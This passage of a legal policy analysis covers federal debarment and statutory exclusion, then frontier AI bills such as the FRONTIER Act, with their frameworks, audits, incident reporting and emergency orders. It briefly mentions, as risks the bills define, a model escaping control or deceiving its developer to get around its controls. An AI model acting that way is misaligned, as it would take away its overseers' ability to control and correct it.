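The other main figure is that one suspension or debarment package can take up to 20 hours to prepare. In March Randall called this figure anecdotal and put it at "upwards of 20 hours." She multiplied it by 500 cases to estimate that the bill would save the inspectors general more than 10,000 hours. That estimate is doubtful because, if agencies never pursued most of these cases, nobody spent 20 hours on each of them. A better argument for the bill is that it would allow the government to exclude many more people for little extra work.

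The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 6916, Federal Program Integrity and Fraud Prevention Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost between zero and $500,000 through 2031. The office expects the bill to affect only a small share of people with federal convictions, and to change who receives federal awards but not how much the government awards. It knew of no comprehensive information on federal penalties for fraud, so CIGIE's analysis is difficult to check against other sources.

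The bill has met little opposition so far. The House Oversight Committee approved it 38 to 2, according to GovInfo (2026). Nobody spoke against it on the House floor on June 8, and it passed without a roll call. It was part of a package described in the House Oversight Committee's *House Passes 11 Oversight Committee Bills to Stop Fraud in Federal Programs* (2026). The Senate received it the next day and referred it to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, according to wtfvote.us' *Federal Program Integrity and Fraud Prevention Act of 2026*. In late August, Modern Action still listed that referral as the latest action.

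### Foreign bribery and self-reporting

The Overseas Contractor Reform Act of 2010 would have required debarment for foreign bribery, but it did not become law. H.R. 6916 would not require debarment for that offense, because its list of felonies omits the foreign bribery statute.

Foreign bribery is a hard case for automatic exclusion because the government may depend on companies to report it. Suppose an engineering firm discovers that its agent abroad paid an official to win a local contract, and nobody outside the firm knows. Under subpart 9.4, a debarring official would weigh a voluntary report in the firm's favor. If debarment were certain once the bribery was established, the firm could lose all new federal business by reporting it, and would have more reason to stay silent.

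The same problem arises when a company decides whether to settle a labor case. Yukins and Drabkin (2024) warn in *Assessing Contractor Labor Law Violations Responsibility and Debarment* that a company may cooperate less if it knows that resolving a case will count against it as a repeated violation. Automatic debarment could also leave the company unable to pay its workers what it owes them.

Whether the threat of exclusion encourages settlement depends largely on what triggers the exclusion. An employer that settles early under the Service Contract Act usually avoids the finding that would lead to a three-year bar, so the threat gives it a reason to settle. Under H.R. 6916, a defendant offered deferred prosecution would have good reason to refuse, or to insist on an agreement without an admission, because admitting responsibility would trigger exclusion.

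Congress could remove this obstacle by counting only court convictions. But prosecutors could then negotiate pleas that avoid the exclusion, as they did when a subsidiary pleaded guilty in place of Pfizer.

Another answer is to treat companies differently if they report themselves. In *What makes a good debarment regime*, a paper on British procurement, Hawley (2020) recommends letting the government exclude a company that has not reported itself if there is sufficient evidence of corruption or fraud, even without a conviction. The threat of exclusion would then give companies a reason to come forward. But the rule would need a deadline, such as the start of a government investigation. Otherwise a company could keep quiet until it expected to be caught and still claim the benefit.

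Nobody can easily measure how many companies would stay silent, because unreported bribes leave no record. The objection is still persuasive for violations that only the company knows about. It is much less persuasive for pandemic fraud by individuals, since a person who invented a payroll to get a loan was unlikely to report it under any rule.

### Labor violations by defense contractors

Congress ordered a study before deciding whether to extend mandatory debarment to more labor laws. Negotiators on the fiscal year 2021 defense authorization bill were concerned about the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules but does not itself exclude violators from federal contracts. GAO had found that 417 defense contractors were cited for willful or repeated violations of the act from 2015 through 2019. The negotiators noted that these were less than half of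 one percent of the Defense Department's contractors and suggested that more responsible companies could replace them.

The Acquisition Innovation Research Center reviewed the law, interviewed officials and people in industry, and analyzed labor enforcement and procurement data. When GAO included willful or repeated violations of workplace safety law, it found 727 companies. They were still only about 1 percent of defense contractors, but they held $208.5 billion in defense contracts over the five years, about 12 percent of the total, which makes replacing them look much harder.

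The share was even higher among the largest contractors. In 2021 the Defense Department committed $259 billion to its top 100 contractors, of which $82.5 billion, or 31.8 percent, went to companies that appeared to have a corporate affiliate with repeated or willful violations of the Fair Labor Standards Act. Four of the ten largest contractors had such an affiliate. Yukins and Drabkin, who led the study, later put the share at one quarter without explaining the difference.

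The $82.5 billion total could include all of a large manufacturer's defense contracts if one subsidiary repeatedly underpaid overtime, even if that subsidiary did no defense work. The total is therefore not an estimate of what the government would lose. A law that excluded only the company that committed the violation would affect a much smaller amount. However, the center may have missed some violators because the Labor Department's data lacked reliable company identifiers.

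The number of companies excluded would also depend heavily on which violations triggered exclusion. Of GAO's 417 contractors, 387 had citations for repeated violations, 18 for willful violations and 12 for violations that were both. A statute that excluded companies for "willful or repeated" violations would therefore have covered all 417, but changing "or" to "and" would have reduced that to 12.

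The center concluded that the way to protect the Defense Department "probably does not lie in expanding statutory debarments" for labor violations. One reason was the Labor Department's reluctance to debar employers even under existing wage laws. Another was that the Defense Department was trying to avoid losing suppliers, especially where it had only one source for a product. The Congressional Budget Office's assumption that other recipients would replace excluded ones is reasonable for small fraudsters, but it might not hold for a company that builds submarines.

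The center acknowledged the opposing argument that a mandatory system which excludes so few violators is "fundamentally broken." It answered that most violators get a chance to correct the problem and remain available to the government. It treats all debarment, including statutory debarment, as protection for the government, never as punishment. The Congressional Research Service, by contrast, describes statutory exclusions as punitive. If Congress wants to deter employers from underpaying workers, a violator's later improvement is a weaker reason to spare it.

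Congress had also asked whether an adjudicatory system should replace the discretionary one. The center described the World Bank's system, which applies specific sanctions to specific kinds of misconduct and lets companies appeal to a board. Common concerns are that it gives officials too little room to work with companies on compliance and that small firms may not be able to afford an appeal.

The study makes no recommendation on what to do about contractors found to have committed willful or repeated violations. It sets out four approaches, which the government could combine:

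- The Labor Department proposes violators for debarment.
- Contracting agencies use discretionary debarment.
- Contracting officers consider labor violations when they decide whether a company is responsible enough for a particular contract.
- Contractors report their own violations in SAM, once a final decision has established them.

The center was more definite about the need for better information. SAM entries usually describe the cause of an exclusion too generally to show whether labor violations were involved, and many procurement officials did not know how to use the Labor Department's data. The center thought fixing these two problems would raise the fewest practical and legal difficulties.

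Making contractors disclose violations would be harder. President Obama ordered this in 2014, but a federal court in Texas blocked the resulting rules in 2016, and Congress and President Trump revoked them in 2017. Under the law that Congress used, an agency cannot reissue substantially the same rule unless a new statute specifically authorizes it.

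## How statutory exclusion differs from discretionary debarment

In discretionary debarment, an official decides whether the government can still trust a company. In statutory exclusion, Congress decides at least part of that question in advance. Some statutes leave so much to officials that their exclusions resemble ordinary debarment more than they resemble other statutory exclusions. A violation of the Drug-Free Workplace Act goes to a debarring official under the usual procedures of subpart 9.4, whereas a Clean Water Act conviction makes a company ineligible before any official has reviewed the case.

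### Four degrees of exclusion

The Congressional Research Service calls an exclusion mandatory if the statute uses the word "shall." This puts the Davis-Bacon Act and the Service Contract Act in the same group, although the Secretary of Labor can excuse violators only under the Service Contract Act. It is more useful to sort the statutes into four degrees, from strictest to loosest:

1. Exclusion by law on conviction. The Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act work this way, and H.R. 6916 would do the same for people convicted of defrauding federal programs.
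2. Exclusion required after an agency finding. Once the Labor Department finds that a builder disregarded its wage obligations, the Davis-Bacon Act allows no exception. The Buy American Act similarly requires a three-year exclusion once an agency finds that a contractor broke the act's rules on a public building.
3. Exclusion presumed unless excused. The Service Contract Act requires "unusual circumstances" for an excuse, while the Walsh-Healey Act lets the Secretary of Labor excuse a supplier without giving any test.
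4. Exclusion merely permitted. This covers the Drug-Free Workplace Act, the Sudan Act and the permissive grounds in health care law.

Mandatory health care exclusion falls between the two strictest degrees. It requires a conviction, but the inspector general's office (HHS-OIG) still has to impose the exclusion, and may first have to decide whether the crime was related to a federal health program.

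Congress also uses a presumption in its annual spending laws. According to *FAR Council Proposes Changes to Harmonize Procurement and Nonprocurement Suspension and Debarment*, a recurring provision bars agencies from funding contracts with a company convicted of a felony in the past 24 months, unless a debarring official has considered exclusion and found it unnecessary. The official has to decide whether to exclude the company but can choose not to.

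The length of an exclusion can matter as much as whether it is mandatory. Under the Sudan Act, an agency head "may" debar a company for a false certification. Under another false-certification law, reproduced by FindLaw, the agency head "shall" debar or suspend the company, but for no longer than two years. That law sets no minimum, so an official could apparently comply with a very short exclusion. The arms control statute in the U.S. Code sets a two-year minimum, but it applies the procedures of subpart 9.4 and provides a waiver for companies that did not knowingly violate it.

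The table lists the main statutes roughly from strictest to loosest, with discretionary debarment last.

| Law | Trigger | Who decides | What it bars | Length | How it ends | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | Criminal conviction | Nobody; the EPA lists the company | Contracts at the violating facility, and at others if the EPA extends the bar | Indefinite | EPA certifies correction | President, or an agency head for that agency's contracts |
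| Clean Water Act | Criminal conviction | Nobody; the EPA lists the company | Contracts at the violating facility | Indefinite | EPA certifies correction | President, or an agency head for that agency's contracts |
| Health care law, mandatory grounds | Conviction for one of four kinds of crime | HHS-OIG | Payment by federal health programs | At least 5 years; at least 10 for a second conviction; permanent for a third | HHS-OIG approves an application | HHS-OIG, at a health program's request; not for patient abuse |
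| Davis-Bacon Act | Disregard of wage obligations | Labor Department | Federal contracts | 3 years | Term expires | None for a single company |
| Service Contract Act | Any violation | Labor Department | Federal contracts | 3 years | Term expires | Secretary of Labor, for unusual circumstances |
| Walsh-Healey Act | Breach of required labor terms | Labor Department | Supply contracts above $10,000 | 3 years | Term expires | Secretary of Labor; no stated test |
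| Drug-Free Workplace Act | Violated duty, or a telling number of workplace drug convictions | Contracting agency | Federal contracts | Up to 5 years | Term expires | Agency head, to prevent severe disruption |
| Sudan Act | False certification | Contracting agency | Federal contracts | Up to 3 years | Term expires | President, for the certification requirement only |
| Discretionary debarment | Any cause serious enough to affect present responsibility | Debarring official | New contracts across the executive branch | Generally up to 3 years | Term expires, or the official shortens it | Agency head, for a compelling reason |

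Some of these bars are narrower than they look. The U.S. Code's *Three-year prohibition on new contracts in case of breach or violation* limits the Walsh-Healey bar to the kind of supply contract that the act regulates, although the Congressional Research Service describes the bar as governmentwide. The U.S. Code's *Drug-Free Workplace* (2017) defines a "contractor" as the department, division or other unit responsible for the work, so debarring one division of a large company does not necessarily exclude the rest.

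Discretionary debarment also has gaps. According to *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule to Harmonize (Almost) Procurement and Nonprocurement*, the FAR Council declined to extend subpart 9.4 to "other transaction agreements," which are flexible deals outside the ordinary purchasing rules.

### Punishment, protection and inducement

Discretionary debarment is meant to protect the government, not to punish, while the Congressional Research Service describes statutory exclusions as "intended as punishments." The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) nonetheless called debarment and suspension "sanctions," which the January 2025 revision changed to "remedies."

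The EPA gives a different purpose for the pollution bars. Section 1532.1120 of its rules in the Code of Federal Regulations refers to a federal policy of buying in a way that improves the environment "by promoting effective enforcement" of the two acts. The government is using its purchasing power to get companies to obey laws that also apply to their private business, rather than to punish them or protect itself from unreliable suppliers.

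How an exclusion ends is better evidence of its purpose than its label. A bar that lasts until the company corrects the problem makes more sense as an inducement than as a punishment, because the company could in principle end it within weeks. The three-year wage bars look more like punishment, since under the current rules a listed employer that repays everyone and replaces its managers still serves the full term. Permanent exclusion from Medicare after a third conviction both punishes the offender and protects the program from someone who keeps defrauding it, so its purpose could be either.

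A company's best defense depends on the purpose of the exclusion. New managers and a better compliance program help against discretionary debarment, but they help against a statutory exclusion only if the statute or its regulations make them relevant. *Time to Pay the Piper*, about the Labor Department's three-year debarment of Garcia Forest Service and its president, says that contractors in Service Contract Act cases face "an even greater uphill battle" than under subpart 9.4.

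### Where officials keep their discretion

All of the mandatory exclusions in the table still involve some discretion, but Congress has mostly moved it to other officials or other stages of the case.

When exclusion requires a conviction, prosecutors have the discretion, as the Pfizer plea showed. Under the wage laws, Labor Department officials have discretion over which violations to take before a judge. Questions can remain even after a company is convicted, such as which facility gave rise to BP's conviction.

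Officials may also decide whether an excluded company can return. The EPA applies a broad test before reinstating a polluter, which brings the protective purpose of discretionary debarment back into a mandatory scheme. Health care exclusion doesn't end automatically after five years either. An excluded provider must apply for reinstatement and remains excluded until HHS-OIG approves it, according to *What Is the OIG Exclusion Statute (42 U.S.C. § 1320a‑7) in Healthcare?* by the compliance company AccountableHQ.

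Some waiver powers are in other parts of the law. The Davis-Bacon Act has no waiver for an individual violator, but the U.S. Code lets the President suspend all the act's wage provisions during a national emergency. Under the Service Contract Act, the Secretary of Labor can grant exemptions from the act's requirements to avoid "serious impairment" of government business, if the exemption is consistent with protecting labor standards. Executive Order 11738 lets the EPA exempt classes of contracts from the order's restrictions, such as those below a certain value or with little potential environmental effect.

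These decisions can be harder to scrutinize than an ordinary debarment. A debarring official has to consider published factors and explain a decision to debar. A prosecutor who accepts a civil settlement does not have to explain how that decision affects the company's federal contracts. Congress also used to require the president to report annually on how the government was carrying out the Clean Air Act bar, but according to the U.S. Code, that requirement ended in 2000.

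### Whether "shall" means that an agency must act

The Congressional Research Service suggests that an agency may have prosecutorial discretion even where a statute says "shall," and cites two Supreme Court cases in support. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Court described the executive branch's "absolute discretion to decide whether to prosecute a case." In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), it said that an agency's decision not to start an enforcement action resembles "to some extent" a prosecutor's decision not to indict.

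The argument is strongest when an official has to start a case, as under the wage laws, and weakest for the pollution bars. The Clean Air Act imposes the bar directly instead of instructing the EPA to exclude a convicted company. It provides that "No Federal agency may enter into any contract" with the company at the violating facility, so the conviction leaves no enforcement decision to make. The health care statute is a harder case because it provides that the Secretary "shall exclude" offenders. An agency could claim that this still requires a decision, but a court has already established the crime, and Congress has specified the consequence.

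Under *Heckler*, Congress can also limit an agency's enforcement discretion, and a mandatory exclusion with a precise trigger seems to do so. But courts generally do not review an agency's refusal to act, so a competitor might struggle to make an agency exclude a violator. A law that forbids every agency to contract with a violator is therefore harder to avoid than one that requires a single official to exclude it.

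### Speed and predictability

Under the pollution bars, exclusion is automatic and fast once a court has convicted the company. But a discretionary suspension can come before any conviction, as it did for BP, and a contested case under the wage laws can take years. Statutory exclusion saves the most time when a company has already been convicted and an agency would otherwise have to prepare a separate case.

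A statute can also make the consequences more predictable, and health care law is the best example. According to the HHS-OIG list of exclusion powers, the minimum exclusion rises from five years to ten after a second offense that requires exclusion, and exclusion becomes permanent after a third. Subpart 9.4, by contrast, lists 17 factors for officials to consider, including a catch-all. When the FAR Council received suggestions for more factors about individuals, it replied that officials could consider them under the catch-all. The catch-all lets officials respond to unusual cases but makes the outcome harder for a company to predict.

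The Service Contract Act suggests that statutory exclusion is not always predictable. It presumes a three-year bar for any violation, yet fewer than 2 percent of cases with violations ended in debarment. The pollution bars start predictably, but how long they last is uncertain, and one BP subsidiary remained ineligible at Prudhoe Bay for more than six years. Discretionary debarment can also be predictable, though not usefully, if nearly all offenders avoid it, as more than 95 percent of convicted fraudsters did in the inspectors general's sample.

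### Matching the exclusion to the offense

Congress can match an exclusion to the type of offense in advance. The pollution laws bar the site where the crime occurred, and the generic drug law bars a company from the approval process it corrupted. These matches are sensible, but they ignore how serious the particular offense was. The Clean Water Act imposes the same bar for a negligent discharge as for knowingly endangering workers. The bar's cost to the company depends mostly on how much federal work the site does.

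The wage laws are worse at matching the penalty to the offense. Under the Service Contract Act, an employer that miscalculates holiday pay and one that cheats its workers for years face the same three-year exclusion unless the Labor Department excuses them.

A debarring official can adjust the length and scope of an exclusion. In 2003, for example, the Air Force suspended three units of a Boeing defense business, rather than all of Boeing, over allegations that former employees had conspired to steal trade secrets from Lockheed Martin during a rocket competition. This flexibility is an advantage over statutory exclusion, provided the official uses it to fit the exclusion to the misconduct and not to spare an important supplier.

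### Room for an agreement

Mandatory exclusion can prevent an agency from offering eligibility in exchange for reform. The clearest example is in health care law, where HHS-OIG can agree to give up only its permissive exclusions. The Service Contract Act's fixed exclusion term has a similar effect once a judge has found a violation and rejected the employer's excuse.

Automatic exclusion can be combined with negotiated reforms if the statute gives an official power over reinstatement. Under the pollution bars, for example, the EPA can reinstate a company through an administrative agreement, as it did with BP. However, an official with this power has less reason to insist on full correction.

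### Agencies that need the supplier

An agency that depends on a company has a reason to keep it eligible. Under discretionary debarment, that agency may decide both whether to debar the company and whether to waive the debarment. According to the Congressional Research Service's 2015 survey, the Defense Department's "compelling reasons" for a waiver included urgency, national defense and the lack of another supplier. A company that nobody can replace would usually have a good case for a waiver.

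The wage laws are less vulnerable to this pressure because the contracting agency decides neither whether to exclude the employer nor whether to excuse it. The pollution laws leave reinstatement to the EPA, but a contracting agency can weaken that protection by exempting its own contracts from the bar. Under the Drug-Free Workplace Act, the contracting agency controls both debarment and waiver.

Even without a mandatory statute, an agency other than the buyer can decide to exclude a company. Any agency can start a discretionary exclusion. In 2008 the EPA temporarily suspended IBM over alleged misconduct in bidding for an EPA contract, and the suspension also applied to the many other agencies that had contracts with IBM. Each of those agencies could still have sought a waiver for its own purchases, though.

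Health care law separates the agency that needs the supplier from the one that grants the waiver. HHS Office of Inspector General's *Health Care Programs* explains that the head of a federal health program can request a waiver if exclusion would cause hardship for the program's patients, but HHS-OIG decides whether to grant it. The program can therefore explain what it would lose without having the power to excuse its own supplier. This separation did not remove the pressure to spare a needed supplier in Pfizer's case, because prosecutors protected the parent company before the inspector general had an exclusion to waive.

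## What frontier AI laws and bills require and punish

The leading bill in Congress on frontier AI, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would fine developers up to $1 million per violation per day but would not bar them from federal contracts. California, New York and Illinois already have frontier AI laws. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so ignoring it violates no statute. A federal exclusion would therefore have to punish violations of new federal duties, and the FRONTIER Act is the best guide to what those duties might be.

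Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) introduced the bill on July 23, 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that they released in June and then split into separate bills (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

### Three tiers of developer

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. Two higher tiers depend on the revenue and AI development spending of the company and its affiliates over the previous three years. Companies in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

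| Tier | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Above $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; pass through an annual audit; register |
| Very large frontier developer | Above $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier for continuing assessments |

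A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that spent $10 billion but had no product to sell would stay in the lowest tier and need no framework. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a position the bill creates, could not close that gap because the bill allows the thresholds to be raised but not lowered.

The definition of an affiliate also seems faulty, because it covers companies that control each other, or share an owner, "through an intermediary." Read literally, it leaves out a subsidiary that its parent owns directly. The sponsors probably did not intend that, but the same definition determines which related companies an emergency order binds.

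### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

The duties mostly concern catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control.

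A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework, which documents its rules for assessing and reducing these risks. The framework must cover the developer's risk thresholds, decisions to release models or use them internally, response to incidents, and the security of its model weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model). The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements.

The developer must also comply with its framework, so breaking its own rules would violate federal law. But it can change those rules, and has 30 days after a material change to publish a justification. A developer that expected to miss one of its own safety thresholds could therefore loosen the threshold first, as long as the new version still met the government's minimum. Developers that promised little would find it easiest to avoid an exclusion for breaking their framework.

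Every year an independent auditor must report whether a large developer has "substantially complied" with its framework. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A report of a serious deviation would be useful evidence of a violation, but not a legal finding.

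All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened. These incidents include theft of model weights, loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

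An incident is not itself a violation, but failing to report one is. Developers therefore have more reason to be honest than contractors do under the Drug-Free Workplace Act, where a contractor's reports of employee convictions count toward its own exclusion. An incident report could still reveal that the developer had broken its framework.

The bill also prohibits knowingly false statements in the reports that developers publish about new models, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also penalizes a large developer that gives false information when it registers, without requiring proof that the developer knew the information was false. The registration rule is therefore the bill's closest equivalent to the Sudan Act's false certification, but it covers matters such as the developer's names, addresses and owners, not the safety of its models. The Future of Privacy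 Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* says the June discussion draft protected employees who report wrongdoing. The introduced bill has no such protections, which would make violations inside a company harder to discover.

### Independent verification

The annual audit checks whether a developer followed its framework. For very large developers, a second outside organization would check whether the framework and safeguards are good enough. The Under Secretary would license these independent verification organizations and could revoke their licenses. They would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which leaves much more room for disagreement than whether a company published a report on time.

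The verifier reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer then has 14 days to describe how it will carry out any recommended corrections, and the verifier has seven days to judge whether that plan would be enough. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

But the bill does not clearly require the developer to make the corrections. Its penalties cover failing to hire a verifier, refusing it access, missing a report or materially misrepresenting the facts. They do not expressly cover inadequate safeguards. A developer could apparently meet its reporting duties even while admitting that it would ignore a recommendation.

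Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix known gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent." Exclusion from federal contracts could be one of those ways, though Fathom does not propose it.

The list of punishable violations also appears to contain a drafting error. It includes the subsection that lets state attorneys general sign up for reports, which imposes no duty on developers, but omits the next subsection, which requires developers to keep records. An exclusion that relied on this list would therefore not cover failures to keep those records.

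### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order after a preliminary determination, normally once the developer has had notice and a chance to fix the problem. It lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
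2. The Secretary can then issue a final order, based on a written finding. It lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding.

At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, the same standard as for a discretionary suspension from federal contracts. Except for constitutional claims, the developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington.

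Each order must state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary must decide a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. This is more predictable than reinstatement under the pollution laws, where the EPA decides afterwards whether a company has corrected the broadly defined "condition" behind its crime.

An order also binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knowingly helps with the restricted activity. It normally covers modified versions of the model too. A developer could not escape by moving the model to a new company, so the order is harder to avoid than the health care exclusion in the Pfizer case.

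A developer could receive an emergency order without having done anything wrong. It could follow its framework, pass every audit and still discover that its newest model was dangerous. The bill reserves its heaviest penalties for developers that breach an order.

### The penalties

| Violation | Maximum penalty | Who can bring the case |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking the duties on frameworks, audits, model reports or incident reports | $1 million per violation per day | U.S. Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has signed up for reports |
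| Breaking the verification duties | $1 million per violation per day | The same |
| Operating a model without registering, giving false registration information or paying the fee late | $10,000 per day | The same |
| Breaching an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | U.S. Attorney General |
| Willfully breaching an emergency order | $1 million fine per violation, 10 years in prison, or both | Federal prosecutors |

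A single violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. For a company just above the $5 billion threshold, that would be more than a fifth of its average annual revenue. A much larger company might be able to afford it, particularly as $365 million is the maximum and a court could impose a smaller penalty.

The Under Secretary cannot impose these fines. The Attorney General or a state attorney general has to sue, so a court would normally make any formal finding of a violation. Under the wage laws, by contrast, the Labor Department can find the violation itself. The pollution bars depend on convictions under their own statutes. A similar bar that depended on a conviction under the FRONTIER Act would probably almost never apply, because the act creates only one crime, the willful breach of an emergency order.

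The bill's penalties do not include exclusion from federal contracts. The word "debar" does not appear, and "contract" appears only in other contexts, such as auditors' staff, subcontractors and state contract law. Words beginning with "exclu" concern matters such as which court has jurisdiction. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not mention exclusion from contracts either.

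### The "exclusive means" clause

An agency could still try to debar a developer under the ordinary rules, on the ground that a serious violation affected the developer's present responsibility. But section 8 of the bill might prevent this in some cases. It makes emergency orders the "exclusive means" by which any federal agency, or the President, may limit the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other federal action that imposed such a limit for that reason would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue to block it.

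An exclusion would conflict with section 8 only if it limited one of those activities and imminent catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason. The bill defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, which could include a federal agency. A developer could plausibly argue that an exclusion limits deployment, because the clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of "conditioning, or otherwise limiting" it. The government could answer that declining to buy a model does not stop the developer from offering it to everyone else.

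The reason for the exclusion probably matters more. If an agency excluded a developer for skipping its audit or lying in a report, section 8 should not apply, because the reason would be the violation. If a debarring official excluded a developer because its newest model seemed likely to escape control, the developer would have a much stronger case that section 8 applies. The bill could therefore make discretionary debarment harder to use against developers of the most dangerous models than it is now.

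Congress could avoid the conflict because section 8 makes an exception for any other law that "expressly refers to this section." A general debarment rule that doesn't mention section 8 would not qualify.

### State laws and state purchasing

The introduced bill would also prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets.

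California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and all frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Unlike the federal bill, SB 53 does not count each day as a separate violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026.

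There is little enforcement to learn from so far. The New York law's main duties have not yet taken effect, and it is unclear whether California has sought any penalties under SB 53.

A similar Utah bill, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable," according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith reports that the bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the coming session.

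The federal bill preserves state laws "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments." A state could therefore probably refuse to buy from a developer that had not published an audited framework, even if it could no longer require every developer to publish one. Other legal limits on such exclusions would still apply. Because the wording refers only to "State governments," it does not clearly protect conditions a city sets for its own purchases.

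### Conditions on Pentagon suppliers

S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, would use military contracts to impose security duties on AI companies. Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced it on September 29, 2026, and it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill covers companies that have or seek Defense Department contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

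These contractors would report their policies on insider threats, access controls, and the theft of model weights, along with any known or suspected security incidents. They would have to submit this information with each bid, recertify it at least every 90 days, and notify the department of acute national security risks within 72 hours.

Repeated certification would fix a weakness of the Sudan Act, which does not punish a company for starting the prohibited business after a truthful bid. The Vanguard USA mentions no exclusion for a false or late report. A contractor that lied would still risk discretionary debarment, and one that left the information out of its bid might not win the contract.

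Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act (H.R. 3434 and S. 1775) as a set of requirements for government purchases of cloud services, data infrastructure and foundation models. In August, the tracker listed the bill as introduced but not passed. The bill's title suggests that it aims to promote competition among suppliers, not to punish unsafe development. Steptoe's summaries of AI bills on civil liberties and consumer protection mention civil penalties and private lawsuits, but not the loss of federal contracts.

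Even without these laws, the Pentagon can choose not to work with a developer. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its Claude models, was not among them.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stands

LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, three from each party, and showed the bill pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November, but that month's elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

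The new version would require more incident reporting. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Trahan released a summary on November 19 under which state laws stricter than the federal one would survive, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. The penalties and the "exclusive means" clause could therefore still change.

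The introduced bill and S. 5601 will each lapse unless Congress passes them before its session ends in early January 2027. The sponsors would then have to introduce new bills, and that would be the simplest time to add an exclusion from federal contracts.

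## Constitutional and statutory limits on automatic exclusion

Congress has wide freedom to bar companies from federal contracts for breaking a frontier AI law. The main limits are that a company must have a fair chance to contest the facts, that a court rather than an agency may have to find some violations, and that Congress can't punish a company by name. States have much less freedom, because the Supreme Court has struck down a state exclusion that punished violations of federal law. No court has yet applied these limits to an exclusion for AI developers, so these conclusions rest on cases from other industries (beans, milk, banking and antivirus software).

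### What hearing the government owes a company

No company has a right to a government contract, but a company can challenge how an agency excludes it. The leading case involved the Thos. P. Gonzalez Corporation, which bought surplus crops for export from the Commodity Credit Corporation, an agency under the Department of Agriculture. In January 1960 the agency suspended the company, its officers and its affiliates by telegram because it suspected the company of using inspection certificates for clean beans to ship beans of questionable quality to Brazil. In May 1962 it sent a letter barring them for five years from the date of the telegram, without giving reasons. By then Thomas Gonzalez had pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor over essentially the same acts.

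In *Gonzalez v. Freeman* (1964), the federal appeals court in Washington overturned the debarments. Judge Warren Burger accepted that the agency could debar dishonest contractors even though no statute expressly allowed it, but the agency needed published standards and procedures. It also had to give the company notice of specific charges, let it present evidence and cross-examine witnesses, and make findings based on the record. The court took these requirements from the statutes that governed the agency and did not decide the constitutional question, though it warned that reading the statutes any other way would raise serious constitutional issues.

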